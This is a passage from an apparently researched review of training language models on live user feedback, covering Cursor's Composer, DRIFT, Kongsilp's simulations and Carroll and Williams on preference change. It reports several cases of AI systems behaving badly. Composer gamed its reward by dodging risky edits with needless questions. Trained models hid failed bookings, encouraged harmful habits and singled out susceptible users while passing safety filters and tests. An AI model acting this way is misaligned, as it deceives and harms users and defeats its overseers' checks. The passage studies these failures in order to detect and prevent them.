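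Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, even an attempt with a 20% chance of success is better than a broken call. The post does not explain how Cursor noticed the problem.

### Questions instead of edits

Composer's second hack was to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. This was harder to recognise than the first hack because it looked polite. Composer learned to do it because part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

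Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function meant "the incentive never reverses". They don't give the function, but a simple invented one has the same flaw. Suppose a rejected edit loses 1 point and everything else earns 0. An edit with a 60% chance of acceptance then earns −0.4 on average, and one with a 95% chance earns −0.05. A question earns 0, so asking scores higher even when the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if they had not stepped in.

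The share of edits that users keep can even rise as this happens. For example, suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are risky. If users keep 95% of the easy edits and 60% of the risky ones, they keep 81 of 100 edits. If Composer asks a question instead of making 20 of the risky edits, users keep 69 of 80, or 86%. The share rises even though 12 fewer requests end with an edit that the user wanted.

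Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and modified the reward function to stabilise the rate. The post doesn't give the new formula. In the invented example, one possible fix is to subtract 0.2 points for each question, so that asking has the higher expected score only when the chance of rejection is above 20%. But the right penalty depends on how much users mind being asked, and a beginner may welcome a question that would irritate an expert. A single penalty would again apply one score to people who disagree.

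### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack effectively serves as a bug report.

Neither of the two hacks fully supports this. A programmer whose task stalled on a broken tool call probably noticed, but Cursor discarded the example, so her reaction couldn't affect the training. In the hack involving clarifying questions, each user may have seen only one sensible question. The problem showed up in the overall rate of edits, which only Cursor could see.

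Developers can sometimes detect cheating in simulations too. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the next model, released in May, was more prone to reward hacking because it had trained on more artificial tasks. Cursor found and diagnosed those hacks with automated monitoring tools.

Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model by definition, if the reward truly captures what users want. But users can react only to what they can see, and some of the most important qualities of code are hard to see.

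A programmer might ask for a login page. One version of the code checks what visitors type, while another skips the check and lets an attacker read the customer database. She can log in with either version, so she keeps whichever she gets. If the safer version is longer and users keep it 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the unsafe one, training favours the unsafe one. An attacker might find the flaw six months later, by which time Cursor could have released more than 800 further checkpoints. She would then report the bug, but far too late for a five-hour training loop to connect her report to the edit.

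Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Their feedback should expose more faults that appear when a program runs, but it won't expose a security hole that the user never tests for.

A code-completion system at Tencent Cloud relies even more on users' checking. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its model trains on the code programmers finally leave in the file. The system records the text on either side of the cursor, waits until the programmer moves elsewhere or changes that text, and treats whatever is between the two sides as the right answer. A second model shortens this answer to a length that someone could check in seconds. Users accepted 35.7% of the trained model's suggestions, up from 25.7%.

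This signal contains more information than a deletion because it includes the programmer's correction. But Dong and colleagues call the final version verified, assuming that programmers check their code because they are responsible for the outcome. A rise in acceptance doesn't show whether programmers check their code, since a careless programmer may accept faulty code as readily as sound code.

### Learning from dissatisfaction

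In ordinary conversation, people have no edit to keep or delete, but they still object when a reply is wrong or unhelpful. WildFeedback is a dataset of about 89,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4, after learning from examples with thumbs ratings, labelled 12% of the conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, propose a way to train mainly on the complaints. Their method, Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training, first trains the model on 491 cases in which a revised reply turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. It then repeats three steps:

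1. Take a reply that dissatisfied a user and treat it as the rejected one.
2. Have the current model write a new reply after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve, and treat this as the preferred one.
3. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

DPO learns from the difference between a better and a worse reply. In methods that take both replies from the current model, the two may become so alike as the model improves that the updates shrink towards zero. DRIFT keeps the disliked reply fixed, so the two replies still differ.

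The researchers compared three methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 4,000 examples for each. The model started at 48.7 on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests.

| Method | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Score after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | One that satisfied a user | The model's new reply | 37.9 |
| Iterative DPO | The model's new reply, written after seeing the complaint | The model's new reply, written without seeing it | 48.9 |
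| DRIFT | The model's new reply, written after seeing the complaint | One that dissatisfied a user | 51.1 |

With all the complaints, DRIFT reached 51.7 after two rounds. In a five-round run, it peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth, while the other two methods peaked after the first. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Corrected for reply length, the rise was from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the apparent gain came from longer replies.

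DRIFT never checks that the new reply is better than the old one. It usually is better if the old reply was poor and the new one answers the complaint. But suppose a man complains because a chatbot correctly told him that his tax deduction isn't allowed. His complaint marks the correct reply as rejected, and the model's next attempt may give in to him. Wang and colleagues found that DRIFT did not make models more toxic or easier to trick into harmful replies, but neither test would detect a growing habit of giving in to mistaken users.

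These experiments also used a fixed set of old conversations. In a live loop, users would complain about the newest model's replies, so the rejected replies would change along with the preferred ones.

### Learning from the user's next message

A complaint often shows which part of a reply was wrong, but DRIFT uses that information only when generating the new reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the same information to judge the original reply token by token. Their method needs no reward model or satisfaction labels. It works because a language model can often identify what was wrong with its reply after reading the user's response.

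After the user responds, the method shows the model the original conversation again, with the user's later message added as a hint. The model doesn't write a new reply. The method instead measures how likely the model would now be to write each token of its old one, and compares that with the original probability:

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i is the i-th token of the reply, y_<i is the part of the reply before that token, and o is the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

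In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and then adds that water is wet, and the user complains that she asked for one word. Given the complaint as a hint, the model would be much less likely to add the extra words. If the probability of one extra word fell from 50% to 5%, its A_i would be −2.3. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would hardly change and the model would learn almost nothing from her message.

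Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and did not get worse on any of the five main measures. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding. The other two models improved only slightly. When the researchers trained on random conversations instead of ones chosen for their feedback, the 8-billion-parameter model gained less and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly.

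They also trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate the replies in WildFeedback, and its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9%. Many of those replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. This may be another reason SPIN did poorly in the DRIFT experiments, since SPIN trains a newer model to prefer the old replies. It may also explain part of DRIFT's success, because a capable new model can often improve on an old model's mistakes.

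The researchers tested personal preferences with simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked concise, casual summaries, the smaller model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. In another test, the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. The benchmarks for COPR and LifeAlign didn't include a reversal like this. A third test introduced three compatible preferences one after another, and the model learned each without losing the earlier ones. But a simulated user follows one written profile at a time, so these results don't show how the method would handle someone who is undecided.

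The theory behind the method similarly assumes that a user has a single utility function, which people may not have. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, adding up A_i over a whole reply gives the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. The method can also reinforce the model's own weaknesses. If a model tends to give in when a user wrongly objects, the hint will make its correct words less likely, and training will make giving in a lasting habit. The researchers warn that follow-up messages could reward misleading or unsafe replies, and that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation.

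Cursor used a related technique to train Composer 2.5, but the hints came from Cursor rather than from users. For example, when the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done with the reminder. Because Cursor controls the hints, a user can't use them to teach the model something harmful.

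### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety testers normally examine a model before release and assume that people will use the same model they tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that this assumption fails if a model learns from its users. It gives the example of a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing. After release, some users object to refusals and say they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that complying pleases users. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

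Testing more often doesn't fully solve this, because if the model starts learning from the tests, it may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. Cassano's remark about fake environments suggests this concern is realistic.

Cursor's loop is safer than the imaginary assistant's in one respect, because the company tests each checkpoint before releasing it. But the tests must fit into a five-hour cycle. Small losses can also add up, as in the coffee example, if Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. A model that lost 0.2 points with each release would be 4 points worse after 20 releases, or about four days. The Oxford initiative proposes a rule that would catch this by keeping a model within a measured distance of the version that testers examined and requiring new tests if it moved too far. It also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns after release.

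Subramani, Arike and colleagues make a related argument in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, on the forum LessWrong. In a 2026 post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they point out that developers currently apply safety measures last, just before release, so nothing afterwards can undo them. Developers lose this advantage if the model keeps learning. Months of experience with real users would also be hard to recreate in a test. They are much less worried about updates that are limited in size and readable by people, and they note that fast updates could help developers correct bad behaviour soon after it appears.

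Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that keeping a model fixed is no safer, because the world changes around it. They give four reasons:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender changes what its users like.
- Outside conditions change.
- The people in charge change their goals.
- Situations arise that never appeared in training.

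A fixed system therefore gets worse until someone retrains it. Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab as a success, along with a matching system at the ride-hailing company Lyft that learns from live results and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. They recommend testing continually and keeping a fallback ready in case the learning system goes wrong.

The two sides worry partly about different failures. A fixed coding model won't know about a software library released last month, and it may recommend a function that has since proved unsafe. But if it refuses to write malware today, it will respond much the same way to the same request next year. Tab's acceptance rate and Lyft's revenue show that live learning can improve a product, but not whether it preserves behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

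Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a feedback signal that developers can trust, and they include the rate at which users accept suggestions among such signals. Composer's clarifying questions show how easily a model can score well on such a signal in the wrong way. Periodic retraining is a compromise that leaves time for thorough tests before each release, though the model will be somewhat out of date between versions. A company that updates faster needs tests that don't depend on users' approval. If a model gradually stops refusing dangerous requests, the people making those requests will be pleased, and their feedback will give the company no reason to switch to its fallback.

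## A year of nightly updates from simulated users

In a simulation, the researcher knows the outcome of every task and can count how often a model learns from mistakes that users approved, which Cursor's figures can't show for Composer. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) does this for small language models that trained every night on their own work from that day. The single-author preprint, dated November 2026, follows 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, each with its own copy of a model.

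The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop. A model that learns on the user's own device could adapt to the user without sending conversations to a company. *LOCAL* (2026) describes such a system, which learns from users' replies and other signs of whether an action helped.

### A day and a night

Most of the lives took place in a 1,000-product version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent receives a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then searches and opens pages until it buys something or has taken 15 steps. WebShop scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by how well the product matches the request, and Kongsilp calls anything below 0.5 a failure.

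Each day has four steps:

1. The agent attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each result.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
3. At night, the model trains on the new lessons and replays recent ones, about 40 to 50 in all once enough have accumulated.
4. In the morning, the model takes an exam of 50 tasks that it never practises, with an average score out of 100.

Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the attempts that the judge accepted, including any that failed. It changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original model. The adapter uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the correction to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. At the rank of 8 that Kongsilp used, correcting a 1,000 by 1,000 grid takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

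The experiments compare five judges:

| Judge | What it bases its decision on |
|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, which a fixed rule reads without error |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase |
| The model, hearing the user | Its own steps and purchase, and the user's words |
| Separate reader | The request and the user's reaction, but never the result |

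With every judge except the true outcome, the agent can retry a rejected attempt once, with the user's comment as a hint. If the judge accepts the retry, the model learns from it and also trains with DPO to prefer it to the first attempt. Part of any gap between lives may therefore come from the retries rather than the judge.

### Scores under each judge

The first comparison used five 14-day lives per judge. The simulated user stayed silent a fifth of the time and otherwise reacted plainly to the outcome. With the true outcome as judge, the average exam score rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and was 63 on day 14. Models that judged themselves reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Those that also received the user's reactions reached 45 and then fell to 23. Models that never trained scored 14, and with so few lives, the self-judging models' final scores were not reliably higher.

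The stated verdict led to an average of 42, with at most seven lessons per life. This user said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase, so no lesson came from a failed one. Three of the lives reached at least 54, and the other two stayed below 20.

Kongsilp then ran five lives for a year with the model judging itself and receiving the user's feedback. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at 15 by day 14, and ended the year at an average of 5, with three of the five lives at 0. A single life that used the true outcome as the judge stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards.

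Changing the adapter did not stop the decline. One design halved the learning rate every four days, and two others froze the old adapter every two days and added a new one. These three designs and the ordinary adapter all scored between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14. Algorithms designed to prevent forgetting protect what a model has already learned, but they can't detect errors in what it learns next.

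### What the agent learned and lost

Before training, the agent bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After 14 days with the true outcome as judge, it bought something on 99%. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before, averaging 67 out of 100 before training and 63 after. The whole improvement in the average score across all tasks, from about 13 (19% of 67) to about 62 (99% of 63), therefore came from buying more often.

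In the reverse case, "collapse", twelve lives scored 3 or less on day 14, and their agents bought something on only 4% of tasks. The experiments show how quickly an agent can gain or lose a simple routine, but they provide little evidence about whether it can learn a shopper's subtler preferences.

### Why self-judging can decay

In the 14-day lives where the model judged itself, between 17% and 47% of the lessons were failures. Such errors can compound even if the judge gets no worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, 13% of its lessons are failures. If it succeeds on only 20% of tasks, 47% of its lessons are failures, which can lower the agent's success rate further.

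A model may also miss the mistakes it can't fix on its own. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty replies with and without a user's feedback. They then asked a Gemini model to compare pairs of revisions in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the fault. The Gemini model chose the right revision 88% of the time when it could fix the fault without help, but 72% of the time when it could not.

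User feedback should help with such mistakes. In real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model fixed 53% of faults with feedback, up from 26% without it, although the automatic check behind these figures agreed only weakly with human labels. The earlier *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of users' feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Kongsilp's models did no better when they received the user's feedback, perhaps because a 0.6-billion-parameter model can't weigh a complaint against its own account of what it did.

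Larger models can decay too. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for matching its own most common answer. On one set of problems, its test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model rewarded for correct answers kept improving. The self-rewarded model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, which maximizes the reward for agreement. The researchers suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak.

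Training on true outcomes does not guarantee stability either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models to write code and rewarded them only when the code passed an automatic checker. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell almost to zero by step 200. The same rise and fall occurred in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. Lin used reinforcement learning, whereas Kongsilp's models mainly imitated successful attempts. This may be one reason the true-outcome lives stayed stable, though the tasks also differed.

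### Thanks for a failed attempt

The separate reader is a second 0.6-billion-parameter model, used so that the agent's model does not grade itself. It does not change during a life. It classifies each reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and the agent learns nothing from unclear reactions. With the plain user, agents using the first version of the reader averaged a score of 40 on day 14, compared with 16 for self-judging models that received the user's reactions. The difference was not statistically clear, because one of the five lives with the reader ended at 6.

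For the next experiment, Kongsilp designed a more realistic simulated user who might complain, settle for a product, move on without comment or give up politely. A second version of the reader had learned from reactions in other kinds of conversation, labeled by a much larger model. In tests, this version mistook only 2.9% of negative reactions for approval.

Two of its five lives reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In the loafers example, the agent bought nothing, and the user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this its top score, so the agent trained on the failed attempt. Each of the three lives that fell had trained on one to three such attempts on its first night.

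The low error rate in testing was misleading because the reader made more mistakes on polite reactions, which were common at first. An untrained agent fails to buy anything on about 24 of its 30 daily tasks, and this user gives up after about half of those failures. The reader later misread 16% of a sample of give-ups and polite complaints. At that rate, the agent would get about two false lessons on the first night, and it would have few correct ones to outweigh them because it seldom bought anything.

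### Asking whether there is a verdict

The third version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for trying, sarcasm, "I guess that'll do" and silence don't count as clear verdicts. The reader rates how good the result was only if the verdict is clear.

On the same sample, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it misclassified as approval fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", that it classified correctly also fell, from 70% to 59%. The test was not independent, because the instructions for labelling the training data included an example almost identical to the thanks in the loafers case. Even the large model that did the labelling classified as approval about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions that it had written itself.

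On day 14, four of the five lives with this reader scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached when the true outcome was the judge. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then declined, even though no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They scored between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, no better than self-judging models.

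These lives had few lessons, about two a day compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome lives. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the decline, because lives with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains until day 14. But lives with the third reader also kept their gains until day 14, and nobody followed the first reader's lives past that day.

The decline may also come from repetition, if the model overfitted to a few old purchases. At two lessons a day, each lesson stays in the replay pool for about three weeks, compared with two or three days at 20 a day. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, as Kongsilp suggests, would show whether scarce lessons cause the decline even when all are correct.

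### When the customer can't see the outcome

The simulated shopper always knew whether a purchase was right, but in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer can't see the database where the agent changes bookings and orders. The benchmark checks the final state of that database. Kongsilp used Gemini 3 Flash, another company's model, as the customer and ran three 30-day simulations for each judge and model size.

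The third reader interpreted the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. In one, the agent had not cancelled all of a customer's flights as requested. The customer still thanked it and said "That is all I needed", and the reader accepted the conversation as a lesson.

The larger model practised airline and retail tasks but never telecom tasks. The table shows the share of exam tasks it completed on the first and last days:

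| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks | Lessons that were successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% | 100% |
| Separate reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% | 20% |

The clearest difference is in airline tasks, where learning from thanks almost eliminated the agent's ability. The overall score also fell when the lessons were correct. Nearly three-quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often, so training may have narrowed its skills. The smaller model lost less when it learned from the reader than when it learned from the true outcome. These results come from few lives and small exams, with no untrained lives for comparison.

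Interpreting the customers' feedback more accurately could not solve this problem, because their thanks were sincere. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when people see only part of what happened, RLHF must, under certain conditions, produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both. Even a developer who knows what people can't see may be unable to infer from their feedback what they want.

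Real people also approve of advice they later regret. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people asked chatbots about products with hidden features and decided whether to buy. One chatbot had been trained on simulated ratings given straight after each conversation. Its rating fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, and the regret rate was 64%.

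The other chatbot had trained on ratings given after a model simulated the outcome of the user's decision. Its average rating hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and the regret rate was 23%. This method removes the reward for raising false hopes, because the chatbot's claims do not affect whether the product is suitable.

The 80% figure also assumes that the benchmark scores success correctly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark. The participants judged that 71% of the conversations the benchmark scored as failures had succeeded. Some participants may have missed an error in the database, but the scoring can also reject a valid solution. Some of the failures for which Kongsilp's simulated users thanked the agent may therefore have been acceptable results.

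Simulated customers may also be too polite. Zhou and colleagues found polite language in 49% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer, compared with 15% of people's. Real customers might therefore thank an agent less often after a failure, but being less polite would not help them notice a mistake they can't see.

### Precision and the number of lessons

Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on the day 14 exam (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean they always scored lower). Without the true-outcome lives, the correlation was −0.61. Among self-judging lives alone, the share of failures hardly separated good lives from bad ones, so most of the pattern comes from differences between judges.

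The correlation is also partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because an agent that has stopped buying produces only failures and so can learn only from failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop lives with a reader, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended between 0 and 3, and none of the other 13 collapsed.

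A few correct lessons could be enough for two weeks. With the stated verdict or the first reader, seven of the eight lives that had any lessons reached between 34 and 61 with seven lessons or fewer. A judge should therefore reject doubtful attempts at the start, when one mistake can make up most of a night's training. The later decline with the third reader suggests that this caution becomes harmful if lessons remain scarce.

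### Tasks without a true outcome

To calculate what share of the lessons came from failed attempts, a developer has to know which attempts failed. WebShop and τ²-bench show this, but there is no such check for matters of taste. If a woman thanks a chatbot for drafting a letter to her landlord, no database records whether the tone was right. A reader can still check whether she approved of the draft or only thanked the chatbot for trying, but a developer can't measure the reader's errors against a true outcome.

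Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do next, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because actions "carry no courtesy". But a user might send a letter unchanged because she likes it or because she is in a hurry.

The simulated shoppers also have fixed preferences. Each wants what the request describes, whatever the agent does. Even the year-long simulations therefore test only whether a model can keep learning a fixed task, not whether it can follow people's changing preferences or avoid changing them itself.

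## When the learner changes what people want

People's tastes can change as they use a system, so a system that trains on their reactions may score better by changing what they want than by giving them what they already want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of this problem.

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has situations, actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects their judgement, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′. The rule for change becomes:

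T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) includes the probability of the next situation and a person's next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. One action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it.

An engineer could treat θ as one more feature of the situation, and a standard algorithm could then learn how people's tastes shift. Someone would still have to decide which tastes to use when judging the result. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

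### Two evenings of videos

Suppose an app recommends one video each evening to a man who likes documentaries and dislikes celebrity gossip. He values a documentary at 4 points and a gossip video at −5. One evening of gossip changes his tastes, and from then on he values gossip at 15 points and a documentary at 1. The table gives the total for two evenings, scored in three ways.

| The app recommends | By his initial tastes | By his tastes at the time | By his final tastes |
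|---|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two gossip videos | −10 | 10 | 30 |

By his initial tastes, the documentaries are much better. If he rates each video on the evening he sees it, the first gossip video loses 5 points and the second earns 15, so gossip scores 2 points more than the documentaries. By his final tastes, even the first gossip video was worth 15. An app that maximised his nightly ratings would change his tastes even if nobody had designed it to.

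The result also depends on how far ahead the app plans. Over a single evening, the documentary scores higher by nightly ratings (4 to −5), while gossip scores higher by his final tastes (15 to 4). Over 30 evenings, gossip scores higher by nightly ratings too (430 to 120). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

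Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust later, and only a system that plans beyond today's click will take that loss into account.

Scoring everything by initial tastes seems to remove the incentive to change people, but it creates other problems. If the man had liked gossip at first and later tired of it, the app would keep recommending gossip to revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the reward model every month might not help, because if the app has kept his tastes from changing, he will give the same answers each time. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that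 served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

Existing methods implicitly choose among these scores. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks use people's tastes at the time, as TAMER does. The standard form of RLHF is closer to using final tastes, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These matches are approximate and depend on simplifying each method.

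### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three in the example.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the system changed them |
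| Initial | By the person's preferences at the start | Can lock in old preferences or leave the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
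| Myopic | By current preferences, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is a rule designed to permit influence when it is clearly good. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system. Among those that qualify, the rule picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

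In the video example, suppose that recommending nothing is worth 0 points. Two documentaries are worth 8 by the man's old tastes and 2 by his new ones, so they qualify. Two gossip videos fail because they are worth −10 by his old tastes. If the app had only gossip to offer, it would have to recommend nothing.

Each of the eight objectives therefore either permits some harmful influence or can be so cautious that the system does nothing useful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective avoids this trade-off. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

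Suppose the app offers mathematics puzzles instead of gossip, to a man who dislikes them at first and comes to love them. Many people would now approve of the change, even though the scores are identical. The formal model can show that a system has an incentive to change someone, but not whether the change is good.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval leads a model to influence them harmfully. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used four settings:

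- conversations like therapy, in which users described a harmful habit
- booking requests, in which the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error
- advice for users who were unsure whether to do something risky
- political questions from users whose opinions were apparent

Other language models played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings levelled off. Their algorithm, a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, so it suits the thumbs data companies already have.

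Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The model encouraged harmful habits, hid failed bookings, left out risks and agreed with extreme opinions. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

In these first tests, every simulated user would reward such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a mix of users. Most preferred sound advice, but a minority responded well to harmful encouragement. Each user came with a short description of their background and character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and behaved harmfully with them, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

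Any policy that treats all users alike loses approval from either susceptible users or everyone else, so the policy with the highest average rating treats the two groups differently. This also makes the harm hard to see, because a model that misbehaved with every susceptible user and nobody else would raise the overall rate of bad conversations by only 2 percentage points.

### How well the safeguards worked

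Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. Filtering often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

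Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Adding safety data improved the test scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on those tests could have become more confident in a model that was still harmful. An AI judge could recognise the more blatant behaviour, but only when it saw conversations like those used in training, and outside testers may not have those.

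Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked the model to reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What the simulations leave open

The obvious objection is that language models played the users. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their settings were unrealistic. In the advice setting, for example, simulated users who took the harmful action went on to have a good experience, which raised their later ratings. But the 2% result means the argument holds even if only a small minority of people sometimes reward replies that harm them, as long as the model can recognise those people.

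A more serious limitation for studying changes in preferences is that the simulated users had no lasting preferences to change. The model mostly exploited weaknesses the researchers had given the users. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to people. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory give the model more opportunity for influence, but the training was too unstable to show any increase in harm. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on approval can teach a model to influence feedback, but it doesn't test whether the model would learn to change what people want over months.

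### Newer models and simulated audiences

Later experiments found similar side effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) trained two Llama models to maximise users' immediate satisfaction and counted how often they made unsupported positive claims. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative.

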